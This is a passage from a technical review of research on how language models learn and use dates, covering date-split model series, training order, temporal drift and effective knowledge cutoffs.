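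Splitting the data also leaves each model with less to train on. Each of TiMoE's six models trained on between 9 and 25 billion tokens, while a single model of the same design trained on all 100 billion. On eight general tests, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning, TiMoE averaged 0.496 and the single model averaged 0.525. The Yearly models in the news experiment were also at a disadvantage because each trained on only part of the data.

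*DatedGPT* goes further and never combines the predictions of its twelve models. A user picks a year by picking a model. Each model took about 2,000 hours of A100 graphics processor time to train. The models are meant to test financial forecasts fairly, since a model trained on news from 2020 can appear to predict 2020 share prices. To check that the cutoffs worked, the team measured perplexity on company headlines from each quarter. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity began to rise around 2020 and then rose steadily, as expected if its training data contained no later news.

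The team also had the models classify 61,290 headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, and compared the answers with the next day's returns. With models whose data ended before the year of the headline, a typical difference in the signal corresponded to a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the return. With the 2024 model, which had seen text from after most of the headlines, the figure was 0.330, so keeping later text out of the training data had a measurable effect.

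A model with a cutoff can still get the order of earlier facts wrong, though. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a similar series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with one cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. They gave each model a list of three American presidents with the years they took office and asked it to name the next. No model named the winner of an election after its cutoff. For elections before the cutoff, the models were right in 67 of 83 cases. The models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 named Barack Obama as the president who took office in 2009, but all ten models with later cutoffs repeated George W. Bush, even though the prompt gave the year.

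This failure may not be specific to time, since small models often copy the previous line of a list. But it is consistent with the training, because the text in each model's data is undated. The failure also weakens the test as evidence that no information from after the cutoffs leaked into the training data, because a model that misses a fifth of the answers it should know could also miss a leaked one.

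In TiMoE, DatedGPT and ChronoGPT-Instruct, the developers separate the training text by date themselves. These projects show that the date of the training text determines which facts a model can know, but not that a network learns to use a date, because none of their networks receives one as a label in training.

### How documents get their dates

All of these designs depend on the dates being right. TiMoE and DatedGPT both date a page by the day Common Crawl fetched it, which can be long after it was written. *DatedGPT* gives the example of a page from the 1990s that Common Crawl collected in 2015.

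A crawl date can be later than the date a page was written but never earlier, since a crawler can't collect a page before it exists. This error is harmless when the date is used as a cutoff, because text from before 2015 can't reveal what happened in 2016. But when the date is used as a label, a page from 2005 labeled 2015 teaches the model that the facts of 2005 still held ten years later.

In the example of the player with two teams, suppose the crawler reached 20 of the 60 sentences about team A only in 2019. The label 2019 now covers 20 sentences about team A and 40 about team B, so the best a model can do for that year is to give team A a probability of one third and team B two thirds. The label then lowers the average loss over all hundred sentences by only 0.42 bits, from 0.97 to 0.55. The most probable answer for 2019 is still team B. But if the crawler reached more than 40 of the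 older sentences late, the most probable answer would become team A, and a model that followed its labels perfectly would get the question wrong. Faro and colleagues mention that old pages in each slice of their data can similarly crowd out current knowledge.

Publication dates are better, but developers can't always get them. Cao and Wang took theirs from an automatic web archive. This works only for text that first appeared on the web, and the archive is less likely to cover obscure sites. Wikipedia keeps the exact time of every revision, but an editor who corrects one sentence may leave an outdated one beside it. According to He and colleagues, scanning printed text can corrupt its recorded publication date, and Cao and Wang point out that a document may have appeared on paper long before its electronic version. Scanning can also introduce errors into the text itself. Wang and colleagues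 used the London *Times* archive only for testing because its average rate of scanning errors from 1785 to 1932 was above 30%.

Even a correct publication date can differ from the time an article is about. Wang and colleagues call that time "content time" and train on both.

Later stages of training raise the same difficulty. A developer who wants a model with a 2013 cutoff can't simply fine-tune it on present-day questions and answers, because the answers may mention later events. DatedGPT's developers had a current model write questions and answers from each year's pages. A program then discarded any that used words missing from the source page, other than function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. He et al. had GPT-4.1 screen existing conversations and kept only those it rated, with full confidence, as containing no knowledge from after 1999. They acknowledge that this filter isn't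 perfect.

A developer could also use a model to estimate missing dates. BiTimeBERT 2.0's results suggest that this might work for whole news articles from a familiar newspaper and period, where the average error was about a year, but would work badly for older or less familiar text.

### What other kinds of label suggest about years

Recent pretraining research has focused more on other kinds of text labels than on years. None of the following experiments isolates the effect of dates, so any conclusions about year labels are inferences.

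The web-address experiments in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* are the most detailed. The team trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, putting the website's name in front of each page for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the last 10%. The model averaged 56.7 on ten general tests. The same model trained without labels averaged 55.7 after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

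The website names worked equally well after the researchers replaced each one with a random string. So a label doesn't need to be meaningful, as long as it marks which pages belong together. Likewise, an arbitrary code for each year should be enough to separate team A in 2017 from team B in 2019. TempoBERT's date tokens are similar, since they were new to the model. But arbitrary codes have no order. If the code for 2019 never appeared in training, nothing would link it to the years just before it, so it wouldn't steer the model toward the latest answers it had learned. The year prefix in the news experiment helped most in years without training news, and a code would probably lose that benefit.

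Labelling all the training text hurt performance when the test left the label out. A model trained with the website name on every document averaged only 50.3 without it, so the team finished training on unlabelled text. Many users won't give a date with their questions, so a developer who trains with years would probably also need to leave some text undated.

It is less clear whether a year is too broad a label to speed up training. Reducing the address to its last part, such as "org", lowered the average from 56.7 to 56.2, which is still half a point above the model with no label. *Beyond URLs*, from November 2025, looked at this question directly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. The team compared broad and fine versions of the same labels and placed them either before or after the text:

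| Label | Number of values | Average score, label before text | Average score, label after text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | very many | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, broad | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, fine | about 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Subject and format, broad | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Subject and format, fine | unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five tokens with no content | 1 | 47.1 | – |

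A model trained with the web address or the fine quality score in front of the text needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels.

The team concludes that only fine labels help in this position, but the table doesn't support a simple rule about the number of values. A quality score with 26 values helped, while a subject label with 576 did not. A year label for text from 2000 to 2025 would also have 26 values, but this result gives little reason to expect that it would help or that it wouldn't. Five tokens with no content gained 0.4 points, most of what the fine quality score gained, so some of the benefit of a prefix may not come from the information in it. A useful control for a year prefix would be to shuffle the years among the texts, which keeps the extra tokens but removes the information about time.

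When the label comes after the text, the model has to predict it, much as BiTimeBERT 2.0 predicts the month. Here the broad quality score helped more than the fine one. The team suspects that predicting the fine score takes up too much of what the model learns. Wang and colleagues found something similar with dates in their earlier work, where predicting the month prepared the model better than predicting the year, but predicting the exact day, out of 7,475, was generally worse. A developer might therefore benefit from having a model predict a month or a year at the end of each page. In a model that reads from left to right, however, a date at the end can't affect the words before it, so users couldn't use it to choose the period of an answer.

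All these scores come from general tests, such as science and common-sense questions, which hardly depend on the year. The most relevant results for a user who leaves out the date come from artificial languages. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars. A grammar here is a set of rules for expanding one symbol into several, in five steps. Each step has two possible sets of rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and five labels record which set the program used at each step. The team trained small models with none, one, three or all five of the labels on half of the strings, and no labels on the other half. Then they gave each model the beginning of a string without labels and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically:

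| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Given five symbols, the model trained on all the labels never produced a grammatical string, while the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time. Given 25 or more, the models trained with labels did about as well as the model trained without them, or slightly better. When the beginning was short, probes could also recover the grammar much better from the activations of the model trained without labels than from those of the models trained with three or five labels.

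Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. If *j* stands for the labels, then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *j*) × P(*j* | *x*),

where the sum runs over all the possible labels. Training with labels makes it easier to learn the first factor, how a string continues under a known grammar. But the model gets less practice at the second factor, working out the grammar from the string. A long beginning makes the grammar obvious, so the lack of practice matters only for short ones. Average loss on unlabelled strings was almost the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the problem. The loss fell below that level only when the test supplied the labels.

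If *j* is the year, the formula describes a question without a date, where the model has to weight its answer for each year by how probable that year is. The short prompt "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" reveals little about the year, and a model trained with year labels might weight the years badly. A longer prompt that mentions his teammates or manager would narrow the year down, and the labels might then do no harm. The comparison is imperfect because five symbols are enough to reveal something useful about the grammar, while a short question about a player may contain no clue to the year.

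TempoBERT's training offers a possible remedy. When it hides the date, the model must predict the date from the words, and so learns the second factor, P(*j* | *x*). A developer could combine this with ordinary year prefixes, so that the model learns both to follow a date and to infer one when the user leaves it out.

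## Experiments that change only the order of training

Developers can also give a model information about time by training it on older pages before newer ones. Companies do something similar whenever they update an existing model with recent text, so training order can act as a temporal signal unintentionally. In the largest experiment of this kind, training in date order shifted the period a model knew best to near its knowledge cutoff. In a much smaller one, researchers could tell from a model's activations when it had learned about each person. Neither result means that the model learned when the facts were true.

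### Ordered and shuffled web snapshots

Fabre and colleagues, at the French laboratory Kyutai, trained two six-billion-parameter models of the same design on 2.5 trillion tokens each, without timestamps. They trained the shuffled model on a mix of Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2024, as most developers would, and the ordered model on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in sequence, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. After each year's data, they saved a copy of the ordered model and trained it separately for another 30,000 steps while gradually reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). This produced eight models with cutoffs from 2018 to 2025. All eight came from a single training run, unlike DatedGPT's models, which were trained separately.

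The team built KairosQA to test the models. It contains 7,167 subject-relation pairs, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. The facts come from Wikidata, as in TempLAMA, and each answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. The team kept only the 20% of subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, so that a wrong answer would be more likely to reflect an error about time than a complete lack of knowledge about the subject. Sports teams, awards, head coaches and public positions account for 88% of the questions about 2024.

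Every question names a year, and the prompt begins with five answered questions about the same year. In the main test, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to four possible answers, adjusted for their length. Many of the wrong options are right answers for neighbouring years. For example, one question asks for the 2024 insect of the year, and the wrong options are the winners from 2022, 2023 and 2025. A model that had learned all the winners but not their years would do little better than guessing, which gives about 25%. In a second test, the model writes its own answer and the researchers score it by F1.

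### Where each model's knowledge peaks

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. After 2020 its accuracy fell steeply, and for 2024 it was close to chance, although it had trained on snapshots from that year. More training didn't help, since checkpoints of the shuffled model from between 315 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens had nearly the same accuracy curve across years.

The shuffled model may learn recent facts less well because older pages appear in more snapshots. Suppose pages stay online forever, and people write one page about each year's head coach during that year. A page from 2020 or earlier then appears in all five years of snapshots, a page from 2022 in three, and a page from 2024 in only one. The shuffled model therefore trains on the page about the 2020 coach five times as often as the page about the 2024 coach. Fabre and colleagues also suspect that this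 kind of repetition is the cause. The count is rough, because deduplication removes some copies and people keep writing about past seasons.

The earlier peak in 2015 needs another explanation, and may come partly from the questions. The requirement that answers change applies only from 2018 on, so the facts may be more stable in earlier years. The neighbouring years then supply fewer wrong options, and the team filled the gaps with invented ones, which may be easier to reject. The mix of questions also changes, with those about head coaches rising from 7% of the total for 2015 to 15% for 2024. These problems affect the shape of each curve, but not the comparison of two models on the same year.

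A model can also score badly on recent years even if it has learned the recent facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models for cases in which the model could produce the newer of two facts when the prompt contained a time cue, but otherwise preferred the older one. All four models had such cases, at rates from 4.1% to 10.3%, and the smallest model had the lowest rate.

Each ordered model, by contrast, did best on the year just before its cutoff. The final one answered 32.4% of the questions correctly for 2020 and 38.6% for 2024, but even the higher score is low for questions about well-known subjects. When it had to write its own answers for 2024, its F1 was about 40 (out of 100) for the most popular tenth of the subjects and only 10 to 15 for the less popular half. Training in order makes recent facts easier for the model to produce, but it doesn't make up for how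 rarely the web mentions most of them.

The team also tested open models from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families on KairosQA, and all of them did worse as the questions became more recent. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but their accuracy declined in the same way. Only the ordered model had a higher F1 for 2023–24 than for 2020–21. On general tests of language and knowledge, it trailed the shuffled model for the first half of training but matched it by the end.

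### Unequal dates

The two runs cover different years because the team had trained the shuffled model before the project began. This matters most for 2024. The final ordered model trained on pages from 2025, many of which presumably discuss 2024, while the shuffled model trained on nothing later than 2024. Some of the gap between them on 2024 questions may therefore come from the newer text rather than the order of training.

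It probably isn't the whole explanation. The ordered model's 2024 copy had the same cutoff as the shuffled model but still peaked the year before, when the shuffled model was already well into its decline. The shuffled model had also trained on more text from the shared years. All of its 2.5 trillion tokens came from snapshots between 2020 and 2024, while only about 1.6 trillion of the ordered model's did. Fabre and colleagues add that the ordered model's extra text from 2018 and 2019 was lower in quality, so it probably didn't give that model an advantage. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

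Interpreting the peak is harder, because a model that tended to give the newest answer it had learned well, whatever year the question named, would also peak near its cutoff. One could rule this out by asking the ordered model about the same subject in several years and counting how often its answer changed correctly. The published scores are averages for each year, so they can't distinguish a model that uses the year in the question from one that tends to give recent answers.

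### The cost in older facts

The final ordered model is weaker on older facts than on recent ones, which Fabre and colleagues interpret as forgetting. Its longer training partly makes up for the loss when it writes its own answers. It still does better on older facts than open models of similar size. Fabre and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither worked.

One was to average the weights of the yearly copies, in the hope that the mixture would keep what each copy knew. The table gives the percentage of KairosQA questions answered correctly:

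| Weights used | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 copy alone | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| All copies equally | 29.7 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
| Each copy counting twice as much as the one before | 32.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 29.6 |

Every mixture did worse than the 2025 copy in every year, including 2018, and the equal mixture was no better than guessing on recent questions. Even in the last row, where the 2025 copy makes up half of the mixture, accuracy for 2025 fell by almost nine points. Averaging weights is riskier than averaging predictions, which is TiMoE's method, because the average of two working sets of weights may not work well.

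The other remedy was replay, which means mixing old text back into training. For the last 30,000 steps, the team used half 2025 text and half 2020 text filtered for educational content. Accuracy on older years rose slightly, but only in the multiple-choice test, and accuracy for 2021 to 2025 fell. Changing the proportions improved accuracy on one group of years but lowered it on the other.

Replay worked much better in an earlier and longer sequence. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to three billion parameters on 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024. They compared each model's loss with that of a reference model trained on all the months together. Without replay, a model trained on 440 billion tokens was slightly better than the reference model on the newest month, but its loss on earlier months was 0.12 bits per token higher.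 When half of each month's text came from earlier months, the loss differed from the reference model's by only about 0.01 bits per token on both the newest month and earlier ones. With replay and a gradually falling learning rate, one continuously updated model nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation.

The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues replayed text from all earlier months throughout training, while the Kyutai team replayed a single year at the end. The measures also differ. A model could predict the text of a 2016 page well and still fail to name the Hornets' coach that year.

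Replay helped on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that the benchmark dates to 1995. But it hurt on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and on PyTorch, a library from 2016. For PyTorch, part of the training with replay used pages written before the library existed.

The same experiments show that the order of snapshots matches the order of facts only loosely. On names in Wikipedia articles from a given month, a model often did best after training on snapshots from years later, even without replay. Li and colleagues suggest that the model kept learning the same facts from later snapshots, perhaps because Common Crawl collects many Wikipedia pages late. A fact's place in the training sequence is therefore an even rougher guide to its date than a crawl date used as a label. Li and colleagues describe adding timestamps to the training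 documents as a promising next step.

### A mark of when the model learned something

Web text can't be used to isolate the effect of training order, because newer pages also differ in content. To remove that difference, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, on one group after another, with five passes through each. Every group had the same kinds of questions, such as when someone was born or what they did, and nothing in the text indicated a group's place in the sequence.

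Afterwards they asked the model a new kind of question about each person, such as what the string means, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four runs with different random names gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the line's direction existed in the model before fine-tuning.

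Group averages can differ even when the groups overlap a lot, so they also trained probes to identify which of two groups a person belonged to, and tested them on people left out of the probes' training data. For the first and last groups, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and more varied sentences, they were right about 80% of the time. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones.

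To test whether the model could use this information itself, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a version trained on two groups and fine-tuned it to identify which group a person came from. It was right for 79.8% of the people left out of the fine-tuning. The model can therefore learn to identify the order, but this doesn't show that it uses the information when it answers ordinary questions.

The mark of training order was also hard to remove. After the sixth group, the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, which did not reward keeping the groups apart. The probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, or 60% with the natural names, and most of the drop came in the first few passes. The result is relevant to goals as well as facts, because the later stages of an assistant's training also run in sequence.

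Ordinary pretraining has a similar but much weaker effect. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training text. The models gave slightly higher probabilities to text from later in training. The correlation was only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it was detectable with enough samples. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training. The developers had shuffled the text, so the effect reflects the order of training and is unrelated to when the text was written.

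### Recency or strength

It is less clear what the direction in the fine-tuned models measures. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained again on one of the six groups, that group moved to the recent end of the line, so the position along the direction doesn't depend only on when a person first appeared in the training data. But when they gave one group 15 passes instead of five, it also moved further towards the recent end. They expect a large enough difference in the amount of training could reverse the order, for example if a group with three passes followed one with 30.

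People the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent group, so the direction may measure how strongly the model remembers someone, and memory tends to be stronger after recent or longer training. If so, a probe can recover the order only because every group had the same number of passes. On the web, where some people are far more famous than others, a well-known name from early in training might look more recent than an obscure one from late in training. Neither recency nor memory strength fully explains why the order remained after the mixed training, because every group was then equally recent and had the same total number of passes.

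The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Probes did no better than chance on a model without the fine-tuning, on a model trained on all the groups mixed from the start, or when the labels were randomly shuffled. Training for one pass per group, with five times as many different sentences about each person, gave the same accuracy as training for five passes, so the effect doesn't require repeating identical text. It also appeared in three small Qwen models and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

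They then checked whether the probes were just detecting larger activations or a more confident model. To do this, they selected people from two groups so that six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size, had nearly the same joint distribution in both. They did the same with seven statistics of the model's output, such as its entropy. Because selecting people leaves less data to train a probe on, they compared the results with random selections of the same size. The balancing lowered accuracy noticeably more than random selection at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing statistics of the text that the model went on to generate lowered accuracy by a few percentage points at most positions.

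These controls are careful, but they measure the model's general confidence, not how well it remembers the right answers about a particular person, so the groups could still differ in memory. The model's record of when it saw individual sentences was also much weaker than its record of when it saw people. When every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased that signal completely.

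### Why order doesn't replace a date

For the player who moved from team A to team B, training in date order makes the model favour team B and may leave a mark showing that it learned about team B later. If a developer reversed the order, the model would favour team A, and any such mark would make team A look more recent, although the player left it years ago. In the Kyutai replay experiment, a mild version of this reversal, putting 2020 text at the end of training shifted accuracy towards older years.

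*Specialists Learn Faster* tests the distinction directly with invented biographies. When the model trained on dated records in chronological order, it kept replacing one period's answers with the next period's, despite the dates. Its accuracy on questions about 2005 rose as it reached the records from around that year and fell as it moved on to later ones. The same happened for later years, and the cycle repeated in each of five passes through the data.

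Zhao and Zhu also examined how the year affected answers inside the models. They took 115 questions about past years whose answers differed from those for 2024, and ran each question once with the past year and once with 2024. Then they copied single activations from the 2024 run into the past-year run and measured how far the answer moved towards the one for 2024. In the shuffled model, information about the year reached the position of the answer in the first layer and had a strong effect. In the chronological model, it built up slowly over the layers and had a much weaker effect, which suggests that the model processed the year but had learned to rely on it very little.

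Models trained in chronological order learn new facts faster than shuffled models. When the records had no dates, the chronological models needed about 50 fine-tuning steps to replace an old fact with a new one, 42% to 58% fewer than the shuffled models. When every record had a date, they needed 27% to 39% fewer.

The two methods also work well together. Zhao and Zhu took the small model trained on shuffled records, half of them dated, which gave the latest answer to 25% of questions that named no year. They trained it a little further on a mixture of dated records from the whole period, in shuffled order, and undated recent records, in chronological order. It then gave the latest answer to 93% of those questions and did as well as before on questions that named a year. When they shuffled the same mixture completely, the model gave the latest answer only 22% of the time.

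In this experiment, the order of the recent records determined the model's default answer, and the dates let it give a different answer when a question named a year. Real web text is much messier than these biographies, but the ordered Kyutai model's default answers depend on training order in roughly the same way. To make that model also answer correctly for a named year, a developer would probably have to add dates to the older text and shuffle it, so that the model has to use the year to tell one answer from another.

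## How models trained without dates go out of date, and whether a prompt can set the date

Models trained without timestamps are less accurate on text or facts from outside the period of their training data, a loss researchers call temporal drift. A model can be out of date because it never learned a newer fact, or because it learned the fact but not when it was true. Measurements of drift can't separate these two causes. Experiments that try to shift a model to another year can partly separate them, because a phrase such as "as of 2022" doesn't supply facts such as who held which job in 2022. If adding the phrase makes the model's answers more accurate, the model had probably already learned those facts.

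### Measuring the drift

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of 287-million-parameter models. One model in each pair trained only on documents from before October 2017. The control model trained on the same amount of text, but with some of the older documents replaced by ones from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted the text of 24,000 other documents from 2018 and 2019.

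On CustomNews, the web news collection that Dhingra and colleagues also used, the older model had a perplexity of 21.33 and the control 18.38, a gap of 16%, or 0.21 bits per word. The gap was 6% on a second news collection and 8% on abstracts of scientific papers. It may be larger on CustomNews partly because 35% of the control's training text came from the two test years, compared with 6% for the other news collection. In all three collections, the gap widened as the test documents moved further from 2017.

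The older model's predictions got worse fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall figure. It was 695 at a word's first appearance in a document but fell to 76 at the second, if the first was still in the model's context. Text in the context can therefore make up for some of what a model's training lacked. Increasing the model's size helped less than using recent training text, as a model trained on recent text beat an out-of-date one that was 60% larger.

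*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) measures how much worse a model becomes at particular tasks, which perplexity doesn't show. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for eight tasks, each time on labelled examples from a single period, and compared the results on a fixed test period. Over five years, the score fell by as much as 40 F1 points for identifying a politician's party from a tweet, and by about one for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Part of the loss on tweets may come from a change in the balance of parties in the data rather than from outdated facts. The collection had more than twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020, so the proportions a classifier learned from 2015 tweets would be wrong for later ones.

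Luu and colleagues also continued GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled text from the test period, but this helped little compared with fine-tuning on labelled examples from that period.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of the age of the pretraining text and the age of the labelled examples separately. They pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned each on the same five tasks, using one period's examples at a time. On average, each year between the fine-tuning and test data lowered scores by 2.84 points, and each year between the pretraining and test data lowered them by 0.41. The second effect is small, but fine-tuning on examples from the test year didn't remove it. It was close to zero in models with only 20 million parameters.

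The latest measurements come from October 2026 and concern pretraining alone. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took three widely used web collections that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection and tested it on every other year. If L(*s*, *t*) is the average loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, the excess loss is

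ΔL(*s*, *t*) = L(*s*, *t*) − L(*t*, *t*).

Subtracting the loss of the model trained on the test year corrects for differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years. It was also larger when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it.

Longpre and colleagues had found the same asymmetry. This is expected because text often discusses earlier events but cannot discuss later ones. Dating text by when it was crawled probably exaggerates the asymmetry, because a web snapshot contains older pages but no newer ones.

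The collections also shifted steadily in the length of documents and the mix of subjects and parts of speech. Some of this reflects how Common Crawl gathers pages. The mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Drift between two years of web text is therefore only a rough measure of how much the world changed between them.

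### Where drift is small

*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) studied four tasks whose correct answers don't depend on time, such as finding names in tweets and judging whether a product review is positive. On some, fine-tuned versions of pretrained models got no worse as the test data became more recent. Training on newer examples still improved the scores on all four.

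They also criticise designs that fix the test period and vary the training period, as Luu and colleagues did. This design measures the benefit of newer training data, but it can't show that any one model gets worse over the years. Luu and colleagues chose it with good reason, because tests from different years can differ in difficulty. Thomas and colleagues give an example with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both were more accurate on questions about newer news articles, but less accurate on a scientific citation task when the papers were newer.

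Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, compared how models performed on five Twitter tasks. Models did worse on later tweets when they had to find names, identify what a name referred to, or detect hate speech, where the test tweets were often about particular events. They lost little or no accuracy in classifying topics and sentiment. This fits the rule that a date is useful only when the answer varies with time. Models whose pretraining included tweets from the test period lost about as much as the others, so training on newer undated text did not solve the problem here either.

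### The date a model's knowledge matches

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text in the training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that a declared cutoff is hard to interpret. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines an effective cutoff as the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and tax law.

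To find a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average.

| Models | Copy of Wikipedia that the developers added | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
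|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020, counted three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | none | about January 2020 |

RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model matched versions of articles from almost four years earlier. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for passages that closely resembled some version of each article. More than 80% of the Wikipedia article versions they found in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Most came from web snapshots, and a snapshot taken in 2023 can hold article versions dating back to 2016.

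These copies matter because training averages over them. The developers can truthfully report a cutoff of March 2023, but one new copy of a footballer's article has little influence beside several old ones that name the player's previous club. Fabre and colleagues suspect that similar repetition caused their shuffled model's poor results for recent years.

Deduplication often fails to remove the extra copies. A program that looks for identical passages keeps both versions of an article even if they differ only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's site, but the model learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites.

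The clearest evidence that the number of copies sets the effective cutoff comes from two versions of Pythia. The standard version trained on three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 and had a sharp minimum in that month. The other trained on the same data after deduplication. Developers use deduplication to improve their data, but here it made the minimum less sharp and moved it earlier, because the old copies from web snapshots now had more weight. Model size did not affect the date among Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters or among LLaMA models up to 65 billion.

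The method has two limitations. Cheng and colleagues rescale each model's perplexities to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show which month fits best but not by how much. Perplexity also covers all the words in an article, most of which stay the same when a footballer changes clubs. A model might match the wording of 2019 and still name the player's 2022 club.

### Missing facts and undated facts

A test of drift can't distinguish a model that never learned a new fact from one that learned it but still gives the old answer. Suppose a player moved from team A to team B in 2019, and two models trained without timestamps both answer "team A" when asked for the player's current club. One model saw too few sentences about the move to learn it. The other learned both clubs and the years, but it answers "team A" because the question doesn't name a year and team A is more common in its training text.

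The two models respond differently when pushed towards recent years. When a question names no year, a model in effect weights its answer for each year by the probability it assigns to that year, as with the missing labels in the artificial languages. The second model has the right answer for recent years but gives those years little weight, so a prompt or some fine-tuning that raises their weight will make it answer team B. Raising that weight doesn't help the first model, because it doesn't have the right answer for recent years.

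In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested which year a model's answers match best. They used Wikipedia tables with a date column to build 20,148 questions that don't mention a date, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They then compared each model's answers with the correct answers for every year. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 with ordinary instruction tuning, was no better on the answers for 2022.

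They then tried three ways of moving Llama 2 to a later year:

- **Prompting.** They added a phrase such as "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, and put five example questions with answers from that year in front of it.
- **Fine-tuning to a year.** They trained the model on 5,000 other questions with the answers for the target year. Neither the training questions nor the test questions named a year.
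- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each training question, they used the most recent answer that the model could already produce, and trained it to state the year of its knowledge before answering.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | F1, answers for 2021 | F1, answers for 2022 | F1, best match in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted to 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompted to 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
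| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning Llama 2 to 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%. The last column, which gives credit for an answer that was correct in any year, hardly changed. The model gave about as many historically correct answers as before, but more of them were correct for 2022. The last column is a generous measure, because the average test question has about 17 different answers and F1 gives credit for partial matches. The gain was also fairly specific to the target year, since fine-tuning to 2021 added 9.4 points for 2021 and only 3.6 for 2022.

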